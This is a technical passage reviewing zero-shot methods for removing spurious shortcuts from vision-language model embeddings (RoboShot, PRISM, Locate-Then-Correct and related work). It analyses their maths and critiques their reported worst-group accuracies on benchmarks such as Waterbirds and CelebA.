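Because QR treats the two lists separately, nothing prevents a helpful direction from pointing partly along a harmful one. Boosting then puts some of the removed component back. Let u and v have length one, and let x̂ be the picture's embedding after removal, so that x̂·v = 0. After boosting, its component along v is

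$$\big(\hat{x} + (\hat{x}\cdot u)\,u\big)\cdot v \;=\; (\hat{x}\cdot u)(u\cdot v)$$

Boosting along u gives the picture a component along v again, unless u and v are perpendicular or the picture has nothing left along u. In the toy example, the cosine similarity between u and v is 0.22. The picture's component along v fell from 0.729 to 0 after removal, then rose to 0.047 after boosting, about 6% of its original value.

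In other pictures the returning component may have the opposite sign, which would push the prediction towards the other background. If u and v are identical, nothing returns, but removal has already deleted the feature that boosting was supposed to strengthen.

Boosting first and removing afterwards would leave no component along v. One could also subtract from each helpful direction its component in the harmful subspace before boosting. Both options prevent boosting from undoing the removal, but they lose whatever part of "long beak" lies along the background direction. Whether the removal matters more than that loss probably depends on how bad the shortcut is.

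The harmful and helpful directions for Waterbirds seem to overlap severely in ALIGN's text embedding space, where Adila and colleagues could not tell them apart. Full RoboShot lowered ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 41.0%, whereas boosting without removal raised it to 56.4%. Adila and colleagues suggest that using only one of the two steps can be better when concepts are intertwined like this. But knowing which step to keep required labelled pictures, which a user of the method wouldn't have. The user could at least check for overlap by computing the cosine similarities between harmful and helpful directions, which requires only the texts.

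### What happens without QR decomposition

Adila and colleagues also ran RoboShot without QR, using the text directions as they came. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B-32, with QR before the slash and without it after:

| Dataset | Classes | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 50.4% / 58.3% | 30.2% / 31.2% | 54.4% / 62.5% |
| CelebA | 2 | 81.5% / 81.6% | 71.3% / 73.2% | 80.5% / 83.5% |
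| PACS | 7 | 83.7% / 82.9% | 84.2% / 37.8% | 86.3% / 33.0% |
| VLCS | 5 | 22.7% / 20.5% | 29.5% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% |

The researchers were surprised that RoboShot mostly worked without QR when there were two classes. With many classes, removal still worked about as well as before, but accuracy with boosting fell sharply. On VLCS, average accuracy with boosting alone was 21.4% without QR, about the same as random guessing among five classes, compared with 76.4% with QR. The other models did no better. For example, ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on PACS with boosting alone dropped from 71.1% to 0.2%.

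Removing a direction a second time has no effect because the component is already zero, but each boost along a direction doubles the component, so two boosts multiply it by four and ten multiply it by 1,024. Opposite directions don't cancel out, since boosting along −u has the same effect as boosting along u. Boosts also compound when the directions are less similar. If the directions share one common part and every two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3, each boost multiplies the common part by 1.3, which makes it about 14 times as large after ten boosts.

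Tasks with many classes produce a lot of this repetition because RoboShot pairs entries across all the classes. With five entries for each of the five VLCS classes, full pairing makes 250 differences between 25 embeddings, and these differences can span at most 24 dimensions. QR would reduce the 250 directions to 24 or fewer, and boosting would double each one once. Without QR, each of the 250 boosts doubles the volume of the 24-dimensional space, so each dimension is stretched on average by a factor of 2^(250/24), or about 1,400, and the part of the picture's embedding outside that space becomes negligible by comparison.

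The stretching is also uneven, which probably does the most harm. The part that most of the directions share grows fastest. If it grows enough, the embedding of every picture is close to some multiple t of a single direction m, and the score for class i is close to t(m·cⁱ). The predicted class is then the one whose prompt has the largest component along m if t is positive, or the smallest if t is negative. No other class can be predicted, so at least three of the five VLCS classes would have an accuracy of zero. If t has the same sign for all pictures, which the shared image centre makes quite possible, every picture is assigned to the same class.

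A two-class task is largely protected from this. Even if one direction dominates completely, the classifier may still work, because t can be positive for one class and negative for the other. There are also fewer directions. Five matched pairs of entries give five directions in five dimensions, so there is little repetition to inflate any of them.

The number of pairs doesn't explain everything. With five entries per class, PACS would have 525 differences in at most 34 dimensions, which is more repetition than in VLCS. Yet CLIP ViT-B-32 kept an average accuracy of 85.5% on PACS with boosting alone. Accuracy must also depend on how similar the directions are and how well the ones that grow most separate the classes.

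Adila and colleagues interpret the two-class results as a sign that the language model's entries already give nearly perpendicular directions, but the first row of the table makes this doubtful. QR would hardly change nearly perpendicular directions, yet leaving it out raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.1 points.

QR may do some harm when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose the second harmful direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the first. What remains after subtracting the shared part has a length of 0.31 and may reflect little more than chance differences in wording. QR scales this remainder to length one, and RoboShot then removes it completely, along with any information about the birds it contains. Without QR, removing the two original directions in turn would take out only about a tenth of the picture's component along the remainder.

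Leaving QR out has mixed results on two-class tasks, however. With both steps, worst-group accuracy was higher without QR in five of eight cases, covering four models on Waterbirds and CelebA. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell for all four models, by 14.2 points for AltCLIP, a version of CLIP with a different text encoder. On the chest X-rays of CXR14, worst-group accuracy fell from 41.6% to 37.2%. QR is clearly necessary for tasks with many classes. For two classes, merging near-duplicate entries before using QR seems a sensible precaution.

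### Averaging phrases to get a cleaner direction

Near-duplicates can also be useful, as in the experiment that averaged the embeddings of many phrases related to "land". Suppose the embedding of phrase i is z + nᵢ, where z is the concept they all share and nᵢ is whatever else comes with that phrase, such as cattle or sky. The average of m embeddings is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(s_i) = z + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

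If the extra parts are independent and of similar size, averaging m phrases shrinks them in proportion to 1/√m, so 25 phrases would cut them to a fifth. RoboShot can then subtract the averaged "water" embedding from the averaged "land" embedding and remove the resulting direction. Using QR on the same phrases instead would have produced many directions, including some that consist mostly of the extra parts, and RoboShot would have removed every one in full.

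Averaging can't remove what the phrases have in common. If most of the phrases about land also encode something about sky, their average will too. It would be worse if they all encoded something about landbirds, because removing the average would then also remove some of the information that identifies the class.

On Waterbirds, averaging raised worst-group accuracy by 23.6 points compared with the single words, but lowered average accuracy by 8.3 points. The margin formula can explain both changes. Removing a direction that captures the background better takes more of the background out of every picture, which helps the classifier with birds in unusual places but removes a useful clue for birds in their usual ones. The single words "land" and "water" gave such a poor direction that removing it had little effect on either accuracy.

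In 2026, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different method, which compares each picture with small reference sets, one for each combination of class and background. In one version, the sets come from pictures whose backgrounds people labelled. In another, called DAT*, CLIP predicts the backgrounds by comparing the reference pictures with text prompts. The researchers replaced the single background descriptions with averages of several phrases and tested both versions on Waterbirds.

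With labelled backgrounds, averaging changed every result by less than half a point. With guessed backgrounds it mattered much more:

| CLIP version | Worst-group accuracy of DAT*, single → averaged | Average accuracy of DAT*, single → averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 64.02% → 74.68% | 82.33% → 78.82% |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.75% → 79.64% | 87.87% → 84.62% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.71% → 69.00% | 82.65% → 73.85% |

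DAT* doesn't remove any directions, so these numbers aren't direct evidence about RoboShot, but they suggest that averaging matters when a method relies on text to recognise the background, as RoboShot always does. Even then, averaging doesn't always help. With ViT-L/14, it lowered average accuracy by 3.25 points and did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

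## Learning a projection from the lists

RoboShot removes and boosts directions with a fixed strength, even if the list entry behind a direction is vague or only partly right. Other methods use the language model's answers as training material, or apply them only to selected parts of CLIP. Most need more computation than RoboShot, and some need labelled pictures.

### Training on unlabelled pictures

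Adila and colleagues propose a trained version of RoboShot themselves, which they call label-free adaptation. It learns a square matrix Π and replaces each picture's embedding x with Πx. If the lists give S harmful directions vʲ and R helpful directions uᵏ, training minimises the average over unlabelled pictures of

$$\mathcal{L}(\Pi x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}(\Pi x)\cdot v^j \;-\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}(\Pi x)\cdot u^k$$

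The loss falls when the new embedding has a smaller dot product with the harmful directions or a larger one with the helpful directions. Training starts from the matrix that best reproduces RoboShot's correction on the same pictures.

The name is slightly misleading, because the method needs labels to choose the final matrix. The researchers tried 9 or 12 combinations of batch size and learning rate per dataset, trained for up to 300 passes through the data, and kept whichever matrix did best on labelled validation pictures. They did this once with the full validation set and once with only 100 pictures.

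These labels matter more than they might seem to, because the loss has no minimum. It is linear in Π, so each training step adds a multiple of (ū − v̄)xᵀ, where ū and v̄ are the averages of the helpful and harmful directions, no matter what Π already is. After any number of steps,

$$\Pi = \Pi_0 + (\bar u - \bar v)\,w^\top$$

where Π₀ is the starting matrix and w is a weighted sum of the training pictures' embeddings. The score of class i therefore changes by (w·x)((ū − v̄)·cⁱ). CLIP's picture embeddings share a large common component, so w·x is probably similar for all of them, and training mostly adds a constant to each class's score. That can help if the classifier picks one class too readily. But if training goes on for long enough, one class wins every time, and only labelled pictures can show when to stop.

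Unlike removal, the loss also depends on the order of the phrases in a pair. If v is "water background" minus "land background", lowering the dot product with v eventually adds land to the embedding rather than reducing the background.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B-32, averaged over five training runs for the trained versions:

| Dataset | RoboShot | Trained, full validation set | Trained, 100 labelled pictures |
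|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.5% | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| CelebA | 80.5% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| PACS | 79.7% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| VLCS | 25.0% | 36.5% | 37.4% |

Average accuracy rose by one to three points on every dataset, but training barely changed accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds. The gain on VLCS looks large, but the five runs had a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of test pictures matters about as much as the training. RoboShot scored 33.0% on VLCS and 86.3% on PACS when Adila and colleagues tested it on all the pictures, compared with 25.0% and 79.7% on the 20% held out here.

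Plain RoboShot also got no benefit from labels in this comparison. Someone with 100 labelled pictures could use them to choose between removal, boosting and both, without any training. On CelebA, removal alone reached 81.5%. Label-free adaptation seems worth trying if the labelled pictures already exist, but collecting them for this purpose is hard to justify.

### Training on descriptions alone

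*PRISM* needs no pictures for training, only the scene descriptions built from its harmful list. It embeds them with CLIP's text encoder and learns a matrix P from the embeddings. Let z(a, y) be the embedding of a description with attribute a and class y after multiplication by P. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\sum_{a\neq a'}\big(1 - z_{a,y}\cdot z_{a',y}\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\sum_{y\neq y'}\max\big(0,\; z_{a,y}\cdot z_{a,y'} - m\big)$$

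where N is a constant that depends on the number of classes and attributes. The sum on the left draws together descriptions of the same class with different attributes, such as a waterbird on a lake and a waterbird in a forest. The sum on the right pushes apart descriptions of different classes with the same attribute, such as a waterbird and a landbird on a lake. It stops pushing once their similarity has fallen to the margin m.

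A small example with two classes and two backgrounds shows why the loss needs both sums. Suppose that each description's embedding has three parts: 2 for whatever all the descriptions share, +1 for a waterbird or −1 for a landbird, and +2 for water or −2 for land. A waterbird on water is then (2, 1, 2) and a landbird on water is (2, −1, 2). The background is twice as strong as the bird. If every embedding is scaled to length one after the projection, and m is 0.6, the possible projections compare as follows:

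| What P removes | Similarity, same bird on different backgrounds | Similarity, different birds on the same background | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| The background | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The bird | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Without projection, a waterbird on water is much closer to a landbird on water than to another waterbird on land. Removing the background brings the loss to zero. Removing everything except the shared part would also fully satisfy the left-hand sum, since all four descriptions would become identical, and only the right-hand sum prevents this.

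The right-hand sum is also why *PRISM* doesn't need a helpful list. Every description contains the name of its class, so the loss preserves whatever separates the class names in CLIP's text space.

*PRISM* multiplies both the picture's embedding and the class prompt's embedding by P before comparing them. The dot product (Px)·(Pc) equals x·(PᵀPc), so the result is still an ordinary zero-shot classifier, with one new vector per class. A low loss shows only that P separates birds from backgrounds in sentences. P helps with photographs to the extent that showing a lake in a picture moves CLIP's embedding in the same direction as mentioning a lake in a sentence.

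### Removing whole phrases or only their differences

PRISM-mini needs no training. It uses the same projection formula as Chuang and colleagues, P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, but the columns of A are the embeddings of the attributes the language model listed, and it applies P to the embeddings of images as well as class prompts. Like theirs, the projection removes the full direction of each phrase's embedding, not only the differences between phrases.

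Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that PRISM-mini's formula removes too much. The formula makes the corrected embedding's dot product with each phrase zero. In their example, the phrases are "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", so the formula also removes the information that the person is a doctor. They instead require the corrected embedding to be equally similar to both phrases, which removes only the difference between them.

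The two approaches are closer than this suggests. In general, n phrases span n dimensions and the differences between them span n − 1, so removing whole phrases removes only one more dimension than removing their differences. That dimension holds what the phrases have in common. Losing it is serious if every phrase contains the class name. But PRISM-mini embeds the attributes without the class, and what "lake" and "forest" share may be little more than the component common to all text embeddings. Removing that component hardly affects which class scores highest. Whether PRISM-mini does the damage that Lian and colleagues describe depends on how the language model words its attributes.

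Lian and colleagues also make the removal partial. Suppose an embedding of length one has a component of length p along the attribute directions and a component of length q at right angles to them. Their method keeps an attribute component of length α and rescales the rest. The more it keeps, the more of the attribute remains, but the less the embedding changes. They minimise the worse of these two quantities over all ways of weighting them, which puts α at the point where they are equal:

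$$\alpha = 1 - \alpha p - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;q$$

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, α is about 0.13. The corrected embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original, compared with 0.80 after full removal. This correction helps protect against a bad direction and needs no training or labels.

Here the user has to name the attribute, such as gender, and the language model only rephrases it. GPT-5 turns "a male doctor" into variants like "a man doctor", and the method averages their embeddings. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested averaged backgrounds made in a similar way, with GPT-4 supplying "forest", "mountain", "terrain" and "ground" as variants of "land".

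### What PRISM gains

*PRISM* reports these results for CLIP ViT-L/14. Subtraction and calibration are the two versions of Chuang and colleagues' method. FairerCLIP, from 2024, trains on pictures and requires the user to name the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.4% | 89.3% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
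| Subtraction | 45.3% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Subtraction and calibration | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% | 92.6% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| PRISM | 84.2% | 93.6% | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| FairerCLIP | 78.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

On Waterbirds, *PRISM* raised worst-group accuracy by 47.8 points and also raised average accuracy, although it was trained without images and nobody supplied information about the background.

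The comparison with RoboShot is less fair than it looks because the two papers use different baselines. RoboShot's worst-group figures in this table match those in its own paper, where uncorrected CLIP scored 27.3% on Waterbirds and 74.3% on CelebA. RoboShot gained 17.9 points on Waterbirds there, but *PRISM* subtracts its own, higher baseline and credits RoboShot with 8.8. Using *PRISM*'s baseline also turns RoboShot's 4.9-point gain in average accuracy on CelebA into a 2.1-point loss. The 45.3% for subtraction on Waterbirds may be a mistake, since Chuang and colleagues report exactly that figure for CLIP with no correction.

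The benefit of training P varies by model and dataset. With ViT-L/14, it added 14.7 points to PRISM-mini's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but only 1.4 on CelebA. With the older CLIP ResNet-50, PRISM-mini lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 75.8% to 70.3%, while the trained version raised it to 83.3%. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the trained version had lower worst-group accuracy than subtraction with calibration (70.2% versus 74.0%), but its average accuracy was 13 points higher. *PRISM* suggests that a weaker model entangles birds and backgrounds more, which makes the shortcut harder to isolate without prompts that name it.

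Training takes only a single pass over some sentences. Choosing the settings is harder. A margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but the learning rate was ten times higher on Waterbirds than on CelebA. A user without labelled pictures would have no good way to choose between the two rates.

The language model matters even more. *PRISM* compared five of them on CelebA:

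| Language model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| o1 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 86.9% |

With two of the five language models, worst-group accuracy was lower than with no correction. *PRISM* attributes the differences to the models' capability, but o1 did worse than GPT-4o mini. The comparison also doesn't show whether the weaker models failed to identify gender as a harmful feature or wrote poor descriptions. With Llama 3.2, average accuracy rose while worst-group accuracy fell by 13.9 points. Since most people in CelebA are not blond, a projection that pushes pictures towards "dark hair" would produce this pattern, and a user who checked only average accuracy would miss the drop.

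Waterbirds and CelebA each have one well-known shortcut, while UrbanCars has two. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) found that on UrbanCars, a classifier trained on PRISM's corrected embeddings did worse than one trained on the uncorrected ones.

### Boosting inside selected attention heads

All these methods change the finished embedding. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead apply a language model's list earlier, inside CLIP's image encoder. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, works on the versions of CLIP with "ViT" in their names, which build a picture's embedding by adding up contributions. Many of these contributions come from attention heads, small units that each gather information from different parts of the picture. If some heads mostly respond to backgrounds and others to birds, it should be possible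 to edit them separately.

Yeo and colleagues choose the heads using labelled pictures, not the language model. In these pictures, the bird and background don't match. For each picture, they measure how much each head contributes to the score of the correct class relative to the other class, and record only the head with the largest contribution. Heads that stand out more in the pictures CLIP gets wrong count as shortcut heads, and those that stand out more in the pictures it gets right count as class heads.

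The correction has two parts, which are the same for every picture:

- It replaces the output of each shortcut head with that head's average output over the dataset, so the head no longer responds to the individual picture.
- It boosts the output of each class head along the helpful directions, with the same formula as RoboShot.

GPT-4o supplies the helpful list, in answer to RoboShot's ChatGPT prompt with an added request for short keywords. There is no harmful list. (The paper illustrates the helpful entries with "water background" and "land background", presumably by mistake.)

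An ablation on Waterbirds makes it possible to see what the list contributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three sizes of CLIP:

| Correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Full RoboShot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Boosting the whole embedding | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Boosting the class heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Averaging the shortcut heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
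| Both head edits | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both head edits, random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Boosting the whole embedding with the helpful features had little effect or made things worse, while boosting the class heads with the same features gained between 17 and 28 points. This suggests that the helpful list is not the only reason for the weak results of boosting on Waterbirds. A direction like "long beak" minus "short beak" may also pick up background in the whole embedding, and less of it in heads that respond mainly to the bird.

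The comparison with RoboShot is uneven, however, because Locate-Then-Correct needs class and background labels for the pictures it uses to find the heads. With backgrounds predicted by CLIP instead, worst-group accuracy was about as good for the two larger models (75.5% and 73.7%), but only 61.8% for ViT-B/16.

The wording of the list still matters. Yeo and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with three sets of features. With ViT-B/16, restricting the boost to a few heads gave a standard deviation in worst-group accuracy of 0.5 points, compared with 2.4 for RoboShot. With ViT-H/14, the figures were 5.5 and 6.2 points, so the restriction did little to reduce sensitivity to wording.

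The gains were also large on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For the ten occupations where ViT-B/16's accuracy differed most between men and women, the gap averaged 74.0 points. Boosting the class heads reduced it to 18.2 points, and both edits together reduced it to 10.0. RoboShot reduced it only to 65.2, or to 56.7 without the harmful list. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards keep GPT-4o from naming gender as a misleading feature of an occupation.

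The benefit nearly disappears when there are many classes. CounterAnimal contains animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass, and CLIP must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Listing the differences between every pair of classes would be impractical, so Yeo and colleagues paired each animal only with the class that CLIP most often confuses it with. Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy on the unusual pictures by 0.2 to 1.1 points, while RoboShot lowered it slightly. Locate-Then-Correct is therefore mainly attractive for tasks with few classes, when users have labelled examples of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

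*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) also edits CLIP's internals, but it finds directions there first and then uses the language model to judge them. It splits weight matrices in the last four layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions, each with a numerical strength, and describes each direction with up to five concepts. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely the concepts relate to "background" or "location". If the rating is 3 or higher, the method sets the direction's strength to zero.

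This avoids a weakness of text directions, because CLIP uses every direction that GPT-5-mini rates. But the user still has to know that the shortcut is the background, because the rating question is about the background. A harmful list could remove this requirement by supplying the features to ask about.

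## What the original method gains on standard benchmarks

PRISM and Locate-Then-Correct both present their results as improvements on RoboShot, so the size of RoboShot's own gains matters. Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot on five image datasets and four text datasets, comparing each frozen model's predictions with and without the correction. They ran four models (ALIGN, AltCLIP and two sizes of CLIP) on Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS. On the chest X-rays of CXR14, they ran only BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to biomedical images. In total, they tested 17 combinations of image dataset and model.

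### Results on images

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after RoboShot, with ChatGPT's lists and both steps:

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B-32 | CLIP ViT-L-14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9% → 54.4% | 27.3% → 45.2% | 50.3% → 41.0% | 35.8% → 54.8% |
| CelebA | 72.7% → 80.5% | 74.3% → 82.6% | 77.2% → 83.4% | 79.7% → 77.2% |
| PACS | 82.1% → 86.3% | 79.8% → 83.9% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 82.6% → 89.5% |
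| VLCS | 20.5% → 33.0% | 4.2% → 12.6% | 33.0% → 39.8% | 24.7% → 25.0% |

On CXR14, BiomedCLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.6%. Overall, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 cases and fell in the other three. The largest gains came on Waterbirds, but the models started so low there that even the best corrected one is only slightly better than chance on its worst group.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.7% to 79.9% for CLIP ViT-L-14, from 90.1% to 78.5% for AltCLIP and from 72.0% to 50.9% for ALIGN. Only CLIP ViT-B-32 improved, from 80.7% to 83.0%. (The paper's main table gives 82.0%, but only 83.0% fits the gap of 28.6 points in the same row.) On CelebA, average accuracy rose by about four or five points for every model, and on the other three datasets it changed by at most 1.5 points. The paper's abstract calls the loss in overall accuracy trivial. The mean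 loss over the 17 cases is only 1.3 points, but that is because gains on CelebA offset much of the large losses on Waterbirds.

Adila and colleagues also compared RoboShot with prompts that name the known shortcut. For Waterbirds, these "group prompts" are "waterbird with water background", "waterbird with land background" and the same two for landbirds. RoboShot had the higher worst-group accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, even though it had no access to the shortcut. But this baseline is easy to beat, since group prompts did worse than no correction in seven of the 12 cases and reduced ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 5.8%.

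The gain on CXR14 may instead come from predicting the neglected class more often. The dataset's two groups are its two classes, so this will raise worst-group accuracy even if the correction removes no shortcut. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 55.3% to 56.2%, as expected from such a shift if both classes count about equally in the average.

### The headline figure

The abstract reports an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy across the nine datasets. The plain mean of the gains in the paper's result tables is much smaller, at 7.4 percentage points over the 17 image cases and 6.4 points over all 25 cases, including the eight text results. Only three of the 25 gains exceed 15.98 points, and all three are on Waterbirds. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the 15.98% figure.

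The gains also depend heavily on the model. Over the four datasets in the table, the mean gain was 12.8 points for CLIP ViT-B-32, 9.7 for CLIP ViT-L-14, 5.9 for AltCLIP and 0.1 for ALIGN.

### Why ALIGN got worse on Waterbirds

RoboShot fails most clearly with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where both worst-group and average accuracy fell. The gap between them still shrank from 21.7 to 9.9 points, the smallest for Waterbirds in the paper's main table. *SAGE* (2025), a later method that uses RoboShot as a baseline, instead reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is high only if both are high. RoboShot lowers this mean from 59.2% to 45.4% for ALIGN but raises it from 41.8% to 57.7% for CLIP ViT-L-14, where by this measure the gain on the worst group outweighs the loss in average accuracy.

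Adila and colleagues attribute the failure to the overlap between harmful and helpful directions in ALIGN's embedding space, which they saw in a plot of the text embeddings.

The accuracies fit this account. Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy to 41.6%, and adding boosting didn't restore it. With 41.0% on the worst group and 50.9% on average, the classifier seems to have lost much of its information about the bird. Removal probably didn't just push nearly all pictures into one class, because accuracy on the other class would then have been close to zero.

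Still, a plot shows only two or three of an embedding's hundreds of dimensions, and the paper gives no cosine similarities between the directions. The problem also doesn't affect ALIGN on every dataset, since the model gained 6.2 points on CelebA and 6.8 on VLCS. It lost 3.3 points on PACS, but boosting caused that loss, and removal alone helped slightly. A simple rule such as "skip removal" therefore won't work for every use of ALIGN.

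### What each step contributes

Adila and colleagues also ran each step alone. Averaging their results over the models gives these changes in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +11.4 | +2.6 | +13.5 |
| CelebA | +3.5 | +0.2 | +5.0 |
| PACS | +0.7 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| VLCS | +0.6 | +4.9 | +7.0 |
| CXR14 | +12.9 | −7.1 | +12.7 |
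| Mean of the 17 cases | +4.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |

Removing harmful features produced most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have a shortcut that a language model can name. It had almost no effect on PACS and VLCS, where the groups are picture styles and photo collections, respectively. Boosting helpful features helped more on PACS and VLCS, perhaps because a better description of a dog is useful in any style. These two datasets also have more classes, so the lack of a nameable shortcut may not be the only reason for the difference.

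Used alone, removal lowered worst-group accuracy in four of the 17 cases, and boosting lowered it in seven. Using both steps gave the best result in nine cases. The combined gain can also exceed the sum of the separate gains. On Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-L-14, removal alone gained 8.5 points, boosting alone gained 2.5, and the two together gained 17.9. This is possible because a prediction changes only when its score crosses the boundary. Removal may bring the score close to the boundary, and boosting may then move it across.

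The paper says that when the two steps together don't improve on the original model, one of them alone still does. This is true in two of the three such cases. The exception is AltCLIP on CelebA, where the uncorrected model had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 79.7%, compared with 75.6% with removal, 79.0% with boosting and 77.2% with both.

Boosting alone lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA for three of the four models. Adila and colleagues also describe it as quite effective there, because it increased the pictures' margins. Boosting makes the embedding longer, though, which can enlarge the margin of a picture that was already right without correcting any that were wrong. Accuracy is a better test of whether the helpful list was useful, and only ALIGN's clearly improved.

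### How many pictures are in the worst group

Some of the worst groups are so small that a few pictures decide the result. The paper lists these sizes:

| Dataset | Test items | Items in the worst group | Effect of one item on that group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5,794 | 642 | 0.2 points |
| CelebA | 19,962 | 180 | 0.6 points |
| PACS | 9,991 | 80 | 1.3 points |
| VLCS | 10,725 | 20 | 5 points |
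| CXR14 | 2,661 | 20 | 5 points |
| CivilComments | 133,782 | 520 | 0.2 points |
| HateXplain | 1,921 | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | 90,078 | 25 | 4 points |
| Gender Bias | 22,750 | 3,594 | 0.03 points |

If a classifier gets a share p of n pictures right, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For CLIP ViT-B-32's corrected accuracy on Waterbirds, this is about ±4 points, far less than the 26.5-point gain. For an accuracy of 30% on 20 pictures, it is ±20 points. Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures reduces the uncertainty, but a gain of 4.2 points on 80 PACS pictures is still only about three more correct predictions.

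The group sizes don't always match the accuracies. In a group of 20 pictures, accuracy can only be a multiple of 5%, so the 4.2% for CLIP ViT-L-14 on VLCS must come from another group. A group of six texts can't produce the 14.0% reported for HateXplain either. The worst group can also change from one model to another, or when RoboShot corrects one group and harms a different one. The gains on Waterbirds are therefore much better established than those on VLCS and CXR14, for which the paper doesn't identify the group behind each score or give a margin of error.

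### Results on text

ChatGPT's lists of harmful features raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points on Amazon and Gender Bias. Adila and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to classify the texts directly. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.5% on Amazon and 86.6% on Gender Bias, compared with 63.8% and 60.1% for RoboShot with the Ada embeddings. ChatGPT was more useful for classifying these texts than for listing features, but direct classification requires a query for every text.

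RoboShot raised BERT's score from 83.7% to 84.9% on Gender Bias and from 64.2% to 64.4% on Amazon, where it was still nine points below ChatGPT. These results give little support to the paper's claim that RoboShot lifts older models to a level comparable with ChatGPT on these two datasets.

Calibration, an existing technique that corrects a model's general preference for certain answers and needs no list of shortcuts, had higher worst-group accuracy than RoboShot in three of eight cases. The largest difference was on Gender Bias with Ada, where calibration reached 77.8%. RoboShot did better in the other five, including both CivilComments cases, though it used annotations of the real shortcuts there. Combining the two methods gave the best results on HateXplain, with 22.8% for BERT and 33.3% for Ada.

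### Whether the content of helpful descriptions matters

Boosting is useful only if the helpful descriptions carry information that CLIP can use. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this for a different way of using descriptions. They started from DCLIP, a method that adds descriptions by the language model GPT-3 to the class prompt, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". If D_c is the set of extended prompts for class c, the score of picture x is the average similarity

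$$\text{score}(x,c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c} s\big(f(x), g(d)\big)$$

where s is cosine similarity. Roth and colleagues replaced GPT-3's descriptions in two ways. In one test they drew a random set from all the descriptions for a dataset and gave every class the same set. In the other, which they call WaffleCLIP, they used random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". They also tried adding a general concept to the prompt, such as "food" for waffles. These are the average accuracies of CLIP ViT-B/32 over eight datasets:

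| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| A general concept | 58.96% |
| Random words and a general concept | 59.47% |
| Random words, GPT-3's descriptions and a general concept | 60.21% |

Nonsense text worked about as well as GPT-3's descriptions. It was 0.2 points less accurate with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.6 points less accurate with ResNet-50. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of DCLIP's benefit comes from averaging over many wordings of the prompt. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description of each class instead of the average. The descriptions still helped a little, since adding them to random words and a general concept raised accuracy by another 0.7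 points.

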